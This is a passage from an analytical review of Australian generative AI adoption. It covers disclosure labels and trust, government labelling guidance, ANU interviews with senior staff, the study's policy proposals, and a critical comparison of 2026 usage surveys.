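The size of the penalty is less clear. The LinkedIn study cites one experiment in which an AI label on human writing lowered trust and another in which a label had no significant effect. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested disclosures on news articles with 40 readers. Only detailed disclosures lowered trust, but with so few readers the experiment could have missed a small effect from shorter ones. Readers also checked sources more, which is one purpose of a label.

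Australians may still have been right to want labels. A reader may want to know whether AI was used so they can trust the document less if it was. Lower trust is useful if the author pasted in text without checking it, but unfair to an author who checked every line.

This loss of trust gives authors a reason to keep quiet. Fang and colleagues found that people who imagined being the writer were much less likely than readers to think disclosure necessary, and in the University of Melbourne study, 60% of Australian employees admitted hiding their AI use at work. But Schilke told Ober that trust falls even further when somebody else exposes the user. Suppose that admitting to AI use lowers trust in an author by 15 points and exposure lowers it by 30. Hiding it would then lose the author less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below half. Voluntary labels may therefore be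 missing from the documents where readers would most want them.

### Australian guidance on labels

Australia's official advice on labelling AI-generated content is voluntary. According to HSF Kramer's *What does transparency for AI-generated content look like in practice?* (2025), the government released the National AI Centre's guide for business, *Being clear about AI-generated content* (2025), on 28 November 2025. ANU's fieldwork had ended almost six weeks earlier. Information Age's *National AI plan takes light touch regulatory approach* reports that the government chose not to make labels mandatory.

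The guide covers visible labels, watermarks embedded in the content and metadata, which is information stored with a file. It distinguishes AI-assisted content, such as a text with corrected spelling, from AI-enhanced content, such as a document that AI has substantially rewritten, and from content that AI has generated in full. (The guide itself discloses that its authors had AI assistance.)

Businesses should disclose more when AI has contributed more and when the content could do more harm. Fox Rothschild's *Australian Government AI Transparency Guide Helpful for US Companies Too* (2025) describes an example from the government's guide, in which a journalist writes an article with an AI word processor and personally reviews it. The guide rates this as a moderate risk and suggests considering a label. Mondaq's *What does transparency for AI-generated content look like in practice?* says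 that correcting the grammar of a casual email may need no disclosure.

This approach fits ANU's results if people do want labels less when AI's share is smaller. It also avoids a weakness in ANU's question, which offered only one label for every document. The National AI Centre's *AI transparency statement* sets out three labels for the centre's own content: "AI-assisted", "AI-modified" and "AI-generated". But the share of AI text isn't always a good guide to its importance. The centre's *Be clear about AI-generated content* warns that even a small edit can change the meaning, as when "did" becomes "did not".

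The guide is less convincing when it tells businesses that transparency can build trust with their customers. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosing AI use reduces trust in the person or company that discloses it. Labels might still make people more confident in what they read generally, since they would have less reason to suspect unlabelled documents. Everyone would share that benefit, but it would be small if few people looked for labels, and the honest author would still lose trust.

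AI companies may end up marking text whether or not its writers want to disclose anything. Cowell Clarke's *Claude is watermarking AI-generated content* says that 82 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have signed the section for AI providers in a European Union code on marking AI content, and that this also affects Australian users. But readers need a special tool to detect an invisible watermark, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 8*, part of the federal government's technical standard for AI, warns that people may remove or copy watermarks. A watermark alone also wouldn't show a patient whether the doctor had checked the letter.

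## What senior people in organisations said

The senior people ANU interviewed mentioned productivity more often than any other reason for adopting AI, but one described spending an hour or two correcting its output. Their organisations were probably well ahead of most in adopting AI. In early 2026, about four in ten smaller Australian firms used AI, and only 7% used it broadly. The interviews explain some of the early adopters' reasoning, but several of the report's policy proposals need more evidence than 15 interviews can provide.

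### Who the researchers spoke to

Herrington and colleagues interviewed six women and nine men from nine organisations. They name six: the federal departments responsible for infrastructure and for employment, the national science agency CSIRO, the National Film and Sound Archive, KPMG and ANU. The other three were private technology companies. The researchers chose industries they considered early adopters of generative AI and found interviewees through their own networks. They spoke to each person once, for about an hour.

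The report doesn't date the interviews, but one interviewee contrasted current policy with that of "the previous Albanese government", so that interview must have happened after Labor won its second term in May 2025.

Interviews like these can reveal reasons and experiences that a questionnaire misses, but not how common they are. People who know AI researchers and work in early-adopting industries are likely to be keener on AI than most. Some of the 15 interviewees also shared an employer, so their experiences may overlap.

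### How remarks became percentages

The researchers transcribed the recordings, removed identifying details and loaded the text into NVivo, a program for sorting interview material. They then coded the text by marking each relevant passage with a theme, such as "productivity" or "inaccuracy", and counted the passages under each theme.

| Reason for adopting AI | Share of remarks | Inhibitor | Share of remarks |
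|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | 27% | Security and privacy | 18% |
| Strategy | 23% | Authenticity | 15% |
| Value | 20% | Inaccuracy | 13% |
| Quality | 14% | Environmental and cultural impacts | 13% |
| Automation | 10% | "Endorsement" | 13% |
| Compliance | 3% | Disappointment | 10% |
| Personal use | 3% | Need for human intervention | 8% |
| | | Anxiety about compliance | 7% |
| | | Explainability | 3% |

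These percentages are shares of coded remarks, not of people or organisations. The 27% for productivity is therefore not the share of interviewees, or of Australian employers, that adopted AI to be more productive. All 15 interviewees may have mentioned productivity.

Herrington and colleagues don't say how many remarks they counted. If they rounded the percentages in the usual way, the smallest totals that fit are 70 remarks about reasons and 61 about inhibitors, or between four and five per person on each subject, though some larger totals also fit. With 61 remarks, security and privacy would have come up 11 times, authenticity nine times and inaccuracy eight times. The 11 remarks about security could have come from 11 people or from just one. The ranking could easily have been different with a different 15 people.

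It also depends on how the researchers divided the themes. Inaccuracy, disappointment with the output and the need for human intervention all concern work that isn't good enough to use as it stands. Together they make up 31% of the remarks about inhibitors, well ahead of security and privacy. "Endorsement" appears in the chart but not in its caption or the discussion, and the researchers don't explain it. It could mean a lack of support from managers, for example, or a reluctance to be seen endorsing AI.

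The word "inhibitor" is also a little strong, since many of these remarks may be reservations about tools people kept using. One interviewee thought about the water and electricity involved "every time I hit generate", so they were evidently still using generative AI.

### Time saved in drafting and lost in correcting

The interviewees used AI for administration, drafting, coding and coming up with ideas. Several of these uses save time only if the output needs little correction. One person said, "I will spend another hour or two just correcting what it has created." Another thought AI could do remarkable things but would always need humans because it could also "make completely stupid mistakes".

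Whether a correction of that length matters depends on the task. Suppose getting a draft from a chatbot takes 15 minutes and correcting it takes two hours. The chatbot would save an hour and three-quarters on a report that would otherwise have taken four hours, but waste 15 minutes on a briefing note that would have taken two. The person doing the work may not know in advance whether the chatbot will save time, because they find the mistakes only when they check the draft.

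*AI adoption insights* (Saadeldin, 2026) reports on a survey for the National AI Centre, a federal body that promotes the use of AI. Only about half of the smaller firms using AI checked its output before it affected customers. The others may save more time by skipping this check, but some of them are leaving customers to find the mistakes.

One interviewee was excited about using AI for software, where it had made prototypes much easier to build, but "blasé" about using it for long documents. The difference makes sense, since a programmer can often test a prototype by running it, while a reader has to check a long document line by line.

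One person worried about having to defend an argument that AI had "neatly packaged up" but that didn't reflect their own position. The researchers call this problem authenticity, and correcting errors doesn't solve it. To defend even an accurate document, its supposed author would still have to do the thinking that the chatbot had made it easy to skip.

Clear rules and training helped some interviewees, and one described mandatory training in ethical and appropriate use. Mandatory training seems to be unusual. ADAPT's *Most Australian leaders see low ROI and poor readiness for AI adoption*, a presentation by an advisory firm that surveys senior executives, reports that 6% of organisations mandate AI training and 23% offer no formal training.

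### AI as hero and AI as villain

Herrington and colleagues also sorted what people said into two kinds of story. In "AI as Hero", the technology makes new things possible, and one interviewee believed we were at the start of a "golden age". In "AI as Villain", it does harm, and one person thought it helped bad actors at least as much as good ones.

The same people told both kinds of story, though the researchers found the overall mood closer to hero than villain. They give no counts for this. Leaders in early-adopting industries would be expected to view AI favourably, and their mood doesn't reflect that of the general public, most of whom took the negative side in other surveys when they had to choose.

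The researchers' other example of the villain story is weaker. The speaker said that "plenty of people" think AI is turning our brains to mush, but may not share that opinion. The researchers suggest that such stories may affect whether organisations adopt AI. That is possible, but managers may also start telling the hero story after an AI project goes well, and one interview per person can't show whether the story or the success came first.

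### How typical these organisations were

Smaller firms are the obvious gap in the interviews. Treasury (2026) counted 2.73 million active businesses in Australia at the end of June 2025, about 97% of them small. Almost two-thirds had no employees.

The National AI Centre's survey covers at least 400 owners and decision-makers in small and medium firms each month. Saadeldin reports that 43% of these firms had adopted AI to some extent between December 2025 and February 2026, compared with 45% in the previous quarter. Adoption was above 50% in services and in health and education, but below 30% in construction and in agriculture.

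Saadeldin describes adoption as "recovering" because it reached 44% in February after a dip in January. With 400 firms, each monthly figure has a margin of error of almost five percentage points either way, so these movements may be due to chance. The two-point fall between the quarters is also too small to count as a real decline. A separate survey by the bank NAB (2026) found a similar level, with 40% of small and medium businesses using AI and another 13% planning to.

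Andrew Leigh, the assistant minister for productivity, wrote in Startup Daily's *Only 7% of Australian businesses broadly use AI. That should worry us* (2026) that 7% of small and medium enterprises reported using AI broadly, though the headline refers to all businesses. Leigh doesn't name a source, but the National AI Centre also has a category for broad adoption, meaning AI embedded in several parts of a business. If the 7% and the 43% adoption figure describe the same kind of firm, about one adopter in six uses AI broadly.

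Leigh argues that a country becomes more productive when useful tools spread to ordinary workplaces. His example is zero-till farming, in which farmers plant crops without ploughing. It took decades to spread, but by the late 2000s, 80 to 90% of Australia's winter cereal regions had adopted it. The comparison is as much a reason for patience as for worry, because farmers first had to see that the method worked on land like theirs.

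A share of firms also differs from a share of workers, because a plumber who works alone counts as one firm, just as a company with 150 staff does. And employees can use a chatbot without the owner thinking of the firm as an adopter. This helps explain how well over half of workers in ANU's survey could have used generative AI when fewer than half of smaller firms had adopted any AI.

Saadeldin reports that 54% of firms that hadn't adopted AI considered it irrelevant to their business, a reason missing from the interviews. About 65% distrusted its decisions or wanted to keep human control, and only 19% said they didn't know how to use it. Saadeldin attributes the 54% to a lack of relatable examples, and some owners probably would change their minds if they saw a similar business using AI well. Others may understand their business better than the survey's sponsor does and be right that AI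 is irrelevant to it.

### How well workers can use it

ANU's interviewees worried about skill gaps within their organisations, and other researchers have tried to measure such gaps. Mandala Partners, a consulting firm, estimated in late 2026 that 51% of Australian workers were AI literate, 38% competent and 4% fluent, according to *Australia has stopped at the shallow end of AI* (Neely, 2026). Mandala's managing partner, Amit Singh, argues for making a substantial share of workers competent instead of trying to make everyone fluent. The firm estimates that AI skills need $17.3 billion in investment over five years.

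Neely's summary doesn't define the three levels or make clear whether they overlap. If they are separate groups, 42% of workers are at least competent and 7% fall below literacy. If the 51% includes the people at the two higher levels, 49% fall below literacy. The two readings would call for very different training programmes.

RMIT's *Beyond Prompting* found that 84% of workers had used an AI tool, but more than half were beginners and only 7% had advanced skills. One of its researchers explains in RMIT's *Are you paying the AI beginner tax* that they graded people on a five-point scale across six skill areas. Younger workers were twice as likely to overstate their skills. Humanova (2026) used a YouGov survey of more than 1,000 knowledge workers and classed one in eight as fluent, meaning they could work with AI on complex tasks instead of using it as a shortcut.

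The differences between 4%, 7% and one in eight don't show a trend or a disagreement, because each team set a different threshold for advanced skill and Humanova left out people such as labourers and drivers. All three found that advanced skill was rare. Humanova also found that senior leaders were more than five times as likely to be fluent as the average office worker. ANU interviewed only senior people, so what they could get out of AI may be a poor guide to what their staff could.

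### Access across the public service

In their summary, Herrington and colleagues report that federal public servants' access to generative AI, and the rules that applied, depended on where they worked. They also report a "consensus" for standard access and clearer direction. The interview chapter contains no quotation or count to support this, and only a few of the nine organisations belonged to the federal government.

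Interviewees in government mentioned eight types of tool, those in industry and research nine, and those in education three. The researchers conclude that industry and research had the widest range, but a lead of one type over government is too small to be meaningful, and few interviewees came from education. The researchers also suggest that security or privacy restrictions may have limited the choice of tools in some workplaces.

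Since September 2024, a federal policy from the Digital Transformation Agency has required most agencies to name an official accountable for AI and publish a statement on how they use it. The government has also been widening access. iTnews' *Fed gov boosts GovAI with models from Google, Nvidia and more* describes a sizable expansion of GovAI, the government's shared AI service. A shared service can offer every agency the same models, but a cautious agency may still restrict how its staff use them. Some differences between agencies are reasonable, because a department that handles welfare records has more to lose from a leak than one that drafts brochures.

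### Adapting a model or building one

The interviewees largely agreed that Australia should adapt existing AI models rather than build its own from scratch. One way to do this is fine-tuning, in which developers train a finished model further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as Australian legal documents. Herrington and colleagues call wholly new national models unrealistic because of the cost and skills required, but don't estimate either. They add that adaptation avoids the energy needed to train a large model. That energy is still used overseas, where the original model is trained.

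Shen (2026) likewise argues in *Why Australia shouldn't try to build its own AI* that Australia can't "brute force its way" to the most advanced AI. Sovereign Australia AI is trying to build an Australian language model on a smaller scale. techpartner.news' *Sovereign Australia AI launches to bring LLM creation onshore* reports that the company has ordered 256 of Nvidia's B200 chips and believes this is the country's largest order of its kind. The leading American developers use many thousands.

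The case for relying on foreign models weakened in mid-2026. Spatial Source's *Geospatial features strongly in Australian AI report* (2026) mentions that by 15 June the United States had banned foreign use of Anthropic's best models. Kim and Brown (2026), in *AI in Australia's interests: Answering the call*, add that OpenAI restricted one of its models to organisations vetted by the US government. Kim had previously argued that Australia should put infrastructure before models. The two now warn, in their piece for the Perth USAsia Centre, a think tank, against depending on technology "whose off-switch is in another country".

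ANU's interviewees were probably right about the cost, but they left out who controls the model being adapted. If an Australian hospital fine-tunes a model that runs on an American company's servers, it can lose access to the model and all its tuning work overnight. If it downloads and adapts an open model, it can keep running that version on its own computers. Kim and Brown recommend open models as a back-up for this reason. They also suggest that Australia, Britain and Canada could build one together, though they admit this would take a great deal of money and coordination.

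Politicians and local firms want to go further than adaptation. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke of Australian and global companies designing and making AI in Australia. *'Matter of urgency': Govt wants frontier AI training in Australia* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government's cyber chief has pressed Anthropic and OpenAI to train their most advanced models there. Hendry (2026) reports in *'Get serious' on sovereign AI, tech leaders urge Canberra* that local technology companies told a Senate committee this wasn't enough. They wanted the government to buy from Australian firms, even if that meant bypassing free trade agreements. They have an obvious interest in such a policy, but they are right that a model owned by an American company isn't Australian just because it was trained in Australia.

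Tech Policy Design Institute's *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) breaks sovereign AI into 103 separate capabilities, so that a country can decide which ones it needs to control. For example, Australia might keep its health data and a back-up model at home but still rent the best foreign chatbot for writing emails.

### The report's six proposals

Herrington and colleagues end with six proposals, which they call policy insights. They rest on very different amounts of evidence.

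| Proposal | Closest support in ANU's data |
|---|---|
| Invest in AI skills and digital inclusion | Survey results on gaps in use and on training |
| Develop standards and education for trustworthy AI | Survey results on labels and regulation; interviewees' concerns about accuracy |
| Help each sector adapt existing models | Interviewees' opinions |
| Build culture and ethics into AI governance, including First Nations data sovereignty | Interviewees' questions about whose values should count |
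| Reinforce human elements such as trust and identity | The hero and villain stories |
| Make Australia a leader in sustainable, values-based AI | Interviewees' hopes |

The first two proposals, on training and standards, have the best support. Use varied widely by age and education, and most adults felt limited by a lack of training or skills, though the survey didn't test whether training would help. The National AI Centre's figures suggest that training alone wouldn't reach most of the smaller firms that avoid AI. On standards, the public clearly wanted labels and a role for government. The standards proposal also includes AI that can explain its decisions, but only 3% of the interviewees' remarks about inhibitors concerned this.

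The proposal on adapting models is sensible, but it is based on a few people's opinions and doesn't cover which models Australia could keep using if a foreign supplier withdrew.

First Nations data sovereignty means that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people control data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge. The researchers cite published scholarship to support it but quote no interviewees on the subject. The case for it is good even without survey data, because the right to control this information doesn't depend on how many people agree. The Australian Government has already committed to the principle in *Spread the benefits*, part of its national AI plan, so the useful question is whether agencies follow it.

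The proposal on human elements is that policymakers should recognise that confidence depends on identity, stories and trust. It doesn't include anything they should do differently, so it is too vague for any data to support or contradict.

The last proposal is an ambition, though one interviewee did want Australia to focus on sustainable practices instead of sovereignty. But another thought the country couldn't have an Australian AI "until we figure out what our identity is". Kim and Brown note that Australia ranked 24th of 36 countries in a Stanford index of AI development and adoption. ANU's data don't show how Australia would get from there to leading the field, or whether other countries would follow.

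## Australian use after the survey, to late 2026

By mid-2026, about half of Australians were using AI every week. In October 2025, ANU had found that slightly fewer than half had ever chosen to use generative AI. Broader survey questions explain part of the difference. Use also grew, mostly because people who already used AI began using it more often.

### What the 2026 surveys counted

*From adoption to autonomy*, a report by the consulting firm EY dated January 2026, found that around three-quarters of Australians had used or interacted with AI in the past six months. This is one of the highest figures, but it also has the loosest wording. "Interacted with" includes people who have dealt with an airline's automated help desk, so the figure doesn't show how many people chose to use a chatbot.

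Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools* (2026) has the largest sample, 14,646 people aged 14 and over, surveyed between January and March 2026. It found that 58% used an AI tool in an average four weeks, with a sampling error of less than one percentage point before allowing for weighting. ChatGPT was the most used at 45%, followed by Gemini (21%), Microsoft Copilot (17%), Canva's Magic Studio, a set of design tools (6%), and Claude (3%). Those five shares add up to 92%, so the average user had used at least 1.6 tools.

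Copilot was the only one of the three leading tools that people aged 50 to 64 used more (18%) than people aged 18 to 24 (11%). Microsoft builds it into Windows and its office software, so many of these older users probably came across it at work. Roy Morgan excludes embedded use from its count for Gemini but doesn't say it does the same for Copilot. A few of the 58% may therefore have used only AI that came with other software.

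auDA, the internet address administrator, repeated its yearly survey between 27 February and 5 March. It drew 2,080 adults from an opt-in panel. auDA's *Digital Lives of Australians 2026 Report* (2026) puts the share who had used AI for at least one purpose at 61%, up from 56% in 2025.

The technology research firm Telsyte surveyed 2,023 people aged 16 and over online in April and May. Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* (2026) reports 17.4 million users, or 77% of that age group. Its definition includes people who use AI features built into phones and other devices, so someone who lets an iPhone rewrite a text message counts as a user even if they have never opened a chatbot.

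Telsyte's figures on frequency are more useful. It found 14.3 million monthly users and 5.2 million daily users, or about 63% and 23% of people aged 16 and over. Its release also reports, in a passage about gig workers, that 66% of all users used AI at least weekly, or about 51% of people aged 16 and over.

A University of Canberra survey of 2,000 adults in August and September 2026 also put weekly use at 51%, with 28% using AI daily. In the ANU survey, about 25% of adults reported weekly use, though that figure probably covers only use at home. The ANU survey found that 48.6% of adults had ever tried generative AI, so weekly use across all settings could not have been higher than that.

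| Fieldwork | Source | Sample | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Herrington and colleagues | 3,577 adults | Deliberate use of generative AI, ever | 48.6% |
| By Jan 2026 | EY | Australians | Used or interacted with AI in six months | About 75% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | Roy Morgan | 14,646 aged 14+ | An AI tool in an average four weeks | 58% |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | auDA | 2,080 adults | AI for at least one purpose | 61% |
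| Apr–May 2026 | Telsyte | 2,023 aged 16+ | Any AI, including AI built into devices | 77% |
| Apr–May 2026 | Telsyte | 2,023 aged 16+ | The same, at least weekly | About 51% |
| Aug–Sept 2026 | University of Canberra | 2,000 adults | AI, weekly | 51% |

### How much of the rise was growth

Growth in use can't explain the whole difference between ANU's figure and Roy Morgan's. In Telsyte's survey, about four in five users used AI in a given month. If that was also true of Roy Morgan's respondents, its 58% would mean that about 70% of people had used AI at some time. Use would then have had to rise from ANU's 48.6% by about 21 points in about four months, more than the roughly 16 points that ANU's respondents recalled for the whole previous year.

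Most of the gap must therefore come from differences in the surveys' methods. Roy Morgan reports on named products such as Copilot and Canva's design tools, which some of ANU's respondents may not have thought of as generative AI.

auDA's yearly surveys are a better guide to growth. After rises of 21 and 11 points, the share of people who had used AI rose by five points in the latest year. This rise is uncertain by about three points either way, so it is probably real but could be as small as two points. Although auDA writes that use "has surged", fewer new people were starting than in earlier years.

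The surge was in how often people used AI. The share of adults who used it regularly or occasionally in their personal lives rose from 29% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. Among people who had ever used AI, the share rose from about half to almost three-quarters. That second share had risen by only three points the year before, when the number of users was growing faster. A jump this sudden can come from a change in the questionnaire, but Telsyte found a similar pattern.

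auDA's figures for work also rose, although one of its tables seems to contain a mistake. The table gives regular or occasional use for work as 54% among consumers and 40% among small businesses. Another table in the same report gives 54% for small businesses, and splits working consumers into office workers (52%) and manual workers (17%). An average of those two groups can't be higher than both, so auDA has evidently swapped the numbers. The correct figure for consumers is then 40%, up from 30% in 2025, or from 27% if the mistake affects the earlier years too.

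Telsyte reports that the number of users grew by more than six million between June 2025 and May 2026. Monthly users increased by 61%. Daily users increased by 160%, from about two million to 5.2 million. The share of users who were daily users therefore rose from less than one in five to three in ten.

The growth in Telsyte's total is harder to accept. Telsyte's figures imply that about half of people aged 16 and over used AI in June 2025, fewer than the 56% auDA had found a few months earlier. A year later, Telsyte's share was 16 points higher than auDA's. Phone makers were adding AI features during that time, and a software update can make someone a user under Telsyte's definition even if they do nothing new.

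Telsyte's respondents may also have been unusually keen on technology. The firm reports 2.9 million users of Claude, almost four times as many as Roy Morgan found in an average four weeks shortly before. Claude may have gained users in between, and Telsyte's count is not limited to four weeks, but both effects would have to be large to explain the difference. Telsyte also found that around one in ten were running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) on a dedicated device. If this means one in ten AI users, that is about 1.7 million people, which is hard to believe.

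As a rough estimate, the share of adults who had ever chosen to use generative AI, which is ANU's definition of use, was probably between about 54% and 65% in October 2026. The lower figure adds auDA's latest yearly growth of five points to ANU's 48.6%, and the higher figure adds the 16 points of growth that ANU's users recalled. Both are below the ceiling of about 67% implied by what non-users had said they would do.

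### Mostly questions and summaries

People used AI more often in 2026, but for much the same purposes. In auDA's survey, 89% of users used it to analyse or summarise content, a category that includes answering questions, and 69% used it to create or improve content. Only 20% used it to automate tasks, such as sending large batches of emails.

Telsyte found that 27% of users had let AI complete tasks for them. Its examples include comparing products, which a person can do by asking a chatbot an ordinary question, so some of these users may not have handed over a task. Only 31% were comfortable with AI doing more to manage their everyday activities, and 39% would let it complete a task if they could approve the last step.

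AI was also becoming a substitute for search engines. According to Telsyte, the share of people who named AI tools as their main way of finding information online rose from 5% to 12% in a year. By comparison, 84.6% of generative AI users in the ANU survey had used it to search for facts for work or study, so most people who ask chatbots questions evidently still look for most things elsewhere.

### The 13.6 million daily users

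Xinhua, citing Jobs and Skills Australia's annual report, reported 13.6 million daily AI users. Roy Morgan had counted the same number of users over four weeks. Both counts could be right only if everyone who used AI during those four weeks used it daily. Telsyte counted 5.2 million daily users, less than half as many, even though it included AI built into devices.

Roy Morgan's release doesn't mention daily use, so the mistake came from either the agency or Xinhua. Xinhua's story opens with people using AI "in their daily lives", which can simply mean in ordinary life, but the next sentence has them using it "on a daily basis". The story alone doesn't show whether Xinhua or the agency changed the wording.

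A second pair of numbers in the Xinhua story has a similar problem. Xinhua reports that over 60% of survey respondents used AI for information and advice, and that 39% used it to generate content for work or study. These figures match the Digital Inclusion Index, where 60.2% and 39% were shares only of people who had recently used generative AI. As shares of all adults, they are about 27% and 18%.

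American figures have gone through the same change. EMARKETER's *GenAI use reaches parity across genders as daily habits diverge* says that half of men and 47% of women in the United States use AI daily. It also says that 30% of adults use chatbots about once a day, but the overall figure can't be lower than the figures for both men and women. The figures come from the Pew Research Center, whose chart title describes the share of men and women who "ever use" chatbots.

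### The 60% credited to Google

Another figure, which began circulating in June, puts AI use at 60% of Australian adults, up from 5% in 2022. AdNews' *The AI brief Australians are handing brands* (2026) attributes the finding to "Google and the Australian Research Council". The article is mainly about a media agency's survey and gives no title, date or sample for this research. The attribution is odd because the Australian Research Council funds research and doesn't usually run surveys itself.

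Google's surveys with Ipsos are one possible source of the 60% figure. They found 38% in late 2023 and 49% in late 2024, and another rise of 11 points would give 60% in late 2025. But nothing connects those surveys with the Research Council. The Digital Inclusion Index is another possible source, since it comes from a research centre that the council funds and contains a figure of 60.2%. But that figure is the share of recent users who looked for information, and Google had no known part in the index. Lovett's post about Google's 2026 report on the opportunities of AI doesn't contain the 60% figure, and it appeared six weeks after the AdNews article.

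The 60% is a plausible estimate of how many people had used AI, since auDA found 61% a few months earlier. auDA is the better source to cite because its sample and method are public. The 5% for 2022 is also plausible, because 4.4% of adults in the ANU survey recalled starting by October of that year. But the comparison with 2022 makes the growth sound more surprising than it was, because ChatGPT was only a month old when that year ended.

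### Older people, women and the regions

Middle-aged people seem to have caught up with young adults. The table compares the Digital Inclusion Index's figures for recent use with Roy Morgan's for use in an average four weeks. Some figures are approximate because they are averages of narrower age groups.

| Age | Roy Morgan, early 2026 | Thomas and colleagues, 2024 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
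| 18 to 34 | 72% | 69% | 3 points |
| 35 to 49 | 72% | 52% | 20 points |
| 50 to 64 | 50% | 35% | 15 points |
| 65 and over | 31% | 13% | 18 points |

The gap between the youngest and oldest groups narrowed from about 56 points to about 41, in large part because use among young adults hardly changed. It was around 70% in the Index, the ANU survey and Roy Morgan's data, although the three measured different things. If most young people who want to use generative AI already do, almost any growth among older people will narrow the gap.

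The rise among people over 65 is probably much smaller than it looks. ANU found in October 2025 that only about 15% of them had ever used generative AI, so that share would have had to double within about four months to reach Roy Morgan's 31%. A difference between the surveys is more likely. But auDA also found more older users than ANU did. It put use among people aged 50 and over at 40%, about the same as the average of Roy Morgan's figures for that group. ANU's definition may have led some older people to leave out things they had used, or the other two surveys may have counted things that ANU meant to exclude.

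*AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) describes an outlook from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that includes Australia. Among older adults abroad, 43% said they stayed away from AI because they saw no need for it, while 12% mentioned a lack of skills and 9% a lack of awareness. ANU's list of reasons did not include seeing no need. If Australians resemble people in other OECD countries, that omission made a lack of skills look more important than it is, at least among older people.

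The OECD's figures also show that people who get online don't necessarily start using AI. Between 2015 and 2025, the share of people aged 55 to 74 who used the internet rose from 58% to 87%, but only 14% used generative AI in 2025.

Both ANU and Roy Morgan had found no clear gap in use between men and women, though Roy Morgan's July 2026 release shows differences in which tools they chose. Men were more interested in developing their skills. In auDA's survey, 56% of working-age men were interested in learning to write instructions for AI, compared with 36% of women.

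People with disability were still much less likely to have used AI. auDA found that 39% of them had, 22 points below the figure for all consumers. The Index had found a gap of about 12 points in recent use in 2024. The two surveys may have defined disability differently, so the figures don't prove that the gap widened, but there is no sign that it narrowed. As in the Index, some of the gap is due to age.

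It is unclear whether people outside the capital cities have caught up. ANU found that they trailed by almost 14 points, but Roy Morgan's June release breaks down use only by age, not by region.

### Little trust in chatbots for news

The University of Canberra's *Digital News Report 2026*, which surveyed more than 2,000 people earlier in the year, found that only 19% of Australians trusted news from chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. Shepparton News contrasts this with the 54% who trusted the news they chose for themselves. That comparison is a little unfair, because people tend to choose sources they trust, and many of those judging chatbots had probably never used one for news. A closer comparison is news on social media, which only 21% trusted.

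People can distrust chatbots for news and still rely on AI for other things. Telsyte found that 81% of people knew about the AI summaries in search results, and half said they would often rely on the summary without opening the page it came from. This may be sensible for finding out how long to boil an egg, but not for checking which medicines are safe to take together.

Advertising could reduce trust further. OpenAI was already testing advertisements in ChatGPT in Australia. Seven in ten people told Telsyte they would choose a free service with advertisements over a paid one without them, but Telsyte didn't offer the option most users already had, a free service without advertisements. Only 27% were comfortable with advertisements inside AI answers, and 52% considered sponsored answers less trustworthy. Since most users don't pay, many may have to accept advertisements they dislike.

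In auDA's survey, 53% of people who used AI at least occasionally felt more positive about its advances than a year before, compared with 12% of everyone else. As in the ANU survey, using AI could make people more positive about it, or being positive could lead them to use it. Using AI at work didn't seem to ease fears about jobs much. Of those who did, 60% expected AI to replace human workers and cause unemployment, compared with 63% of those who didn't. Across all consumers, the share who expected this rose from 58% to 63% in a year, even as use grew.

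### How Australia compares with other countries

Australians probably use generative AI more than people in the average OECD country. Gibson reports that 37% of people across the OECD used it in 2025, compared with ANU's 48.6% for Australia. Gibson gives no separate figure for Australia and doesn't say what period the 37% covers. If it covers only recent use, some of the difference comes from ANU counting people who tried generative AI once and gave up.

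Australia's use of generative AI is closest to the OECD's among young people. Across the OECD, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI, and Roy Morgan found the same share of Australians aged 18 to 24 using AI tools a few months later. Australia's lead seems to come from older people. In the Digital Inclusion Index, about 24% of Australians aged 55 to 74 had recently used generative AI in 2024, ten percentage points more than the OECD found a year later. The Index recruits by post, so this lead is unlikely to come only from oversampling internet enthusiasts.

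Business figures are harder to compare because surveys measure adoption differently. In the OECD, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, as did 52% of those with at least 250. The National AI Centre found that 43% of small and medium Australian firms had adopted AI to some extent, which can include an owner occasionally asking ChatGPT for help with an email. Official business surveys often ask about specific technologies, which tends to produce lower figures.

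AI use in the United States seems to be close to Australia's. Pew surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, using a panel it recruits by random sampling. According to EMARKETER's summary, 49% had used an AI chatbot, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew worded the earlier question differently. ANU found almost the same share in Australia four months earlier, but it also counted image generators and used a volunteer panel that probably included too many keen users.

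ChatGPT appears to be more widely used in Australia than in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026) shows that 44% of American men and 44% of women had ever used it. Roy Morgan found that 45% of Australians used it in an average four weeks, so the share who had ever used it must be higher. American men were nine percentage points more likely than women to use each of Gemini and Copilot, which resembles Roy Morgan's finding that men and women use AI about equally but choose different tools.

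Judging by these comparisons, the 20-point lead over America that Google and Ipsos reported in 2024 looks too large. Australia appears to have almost no lead when ANU's figure is compared with Pew's, and a lead of several points when Roy Morgan's is used instead.
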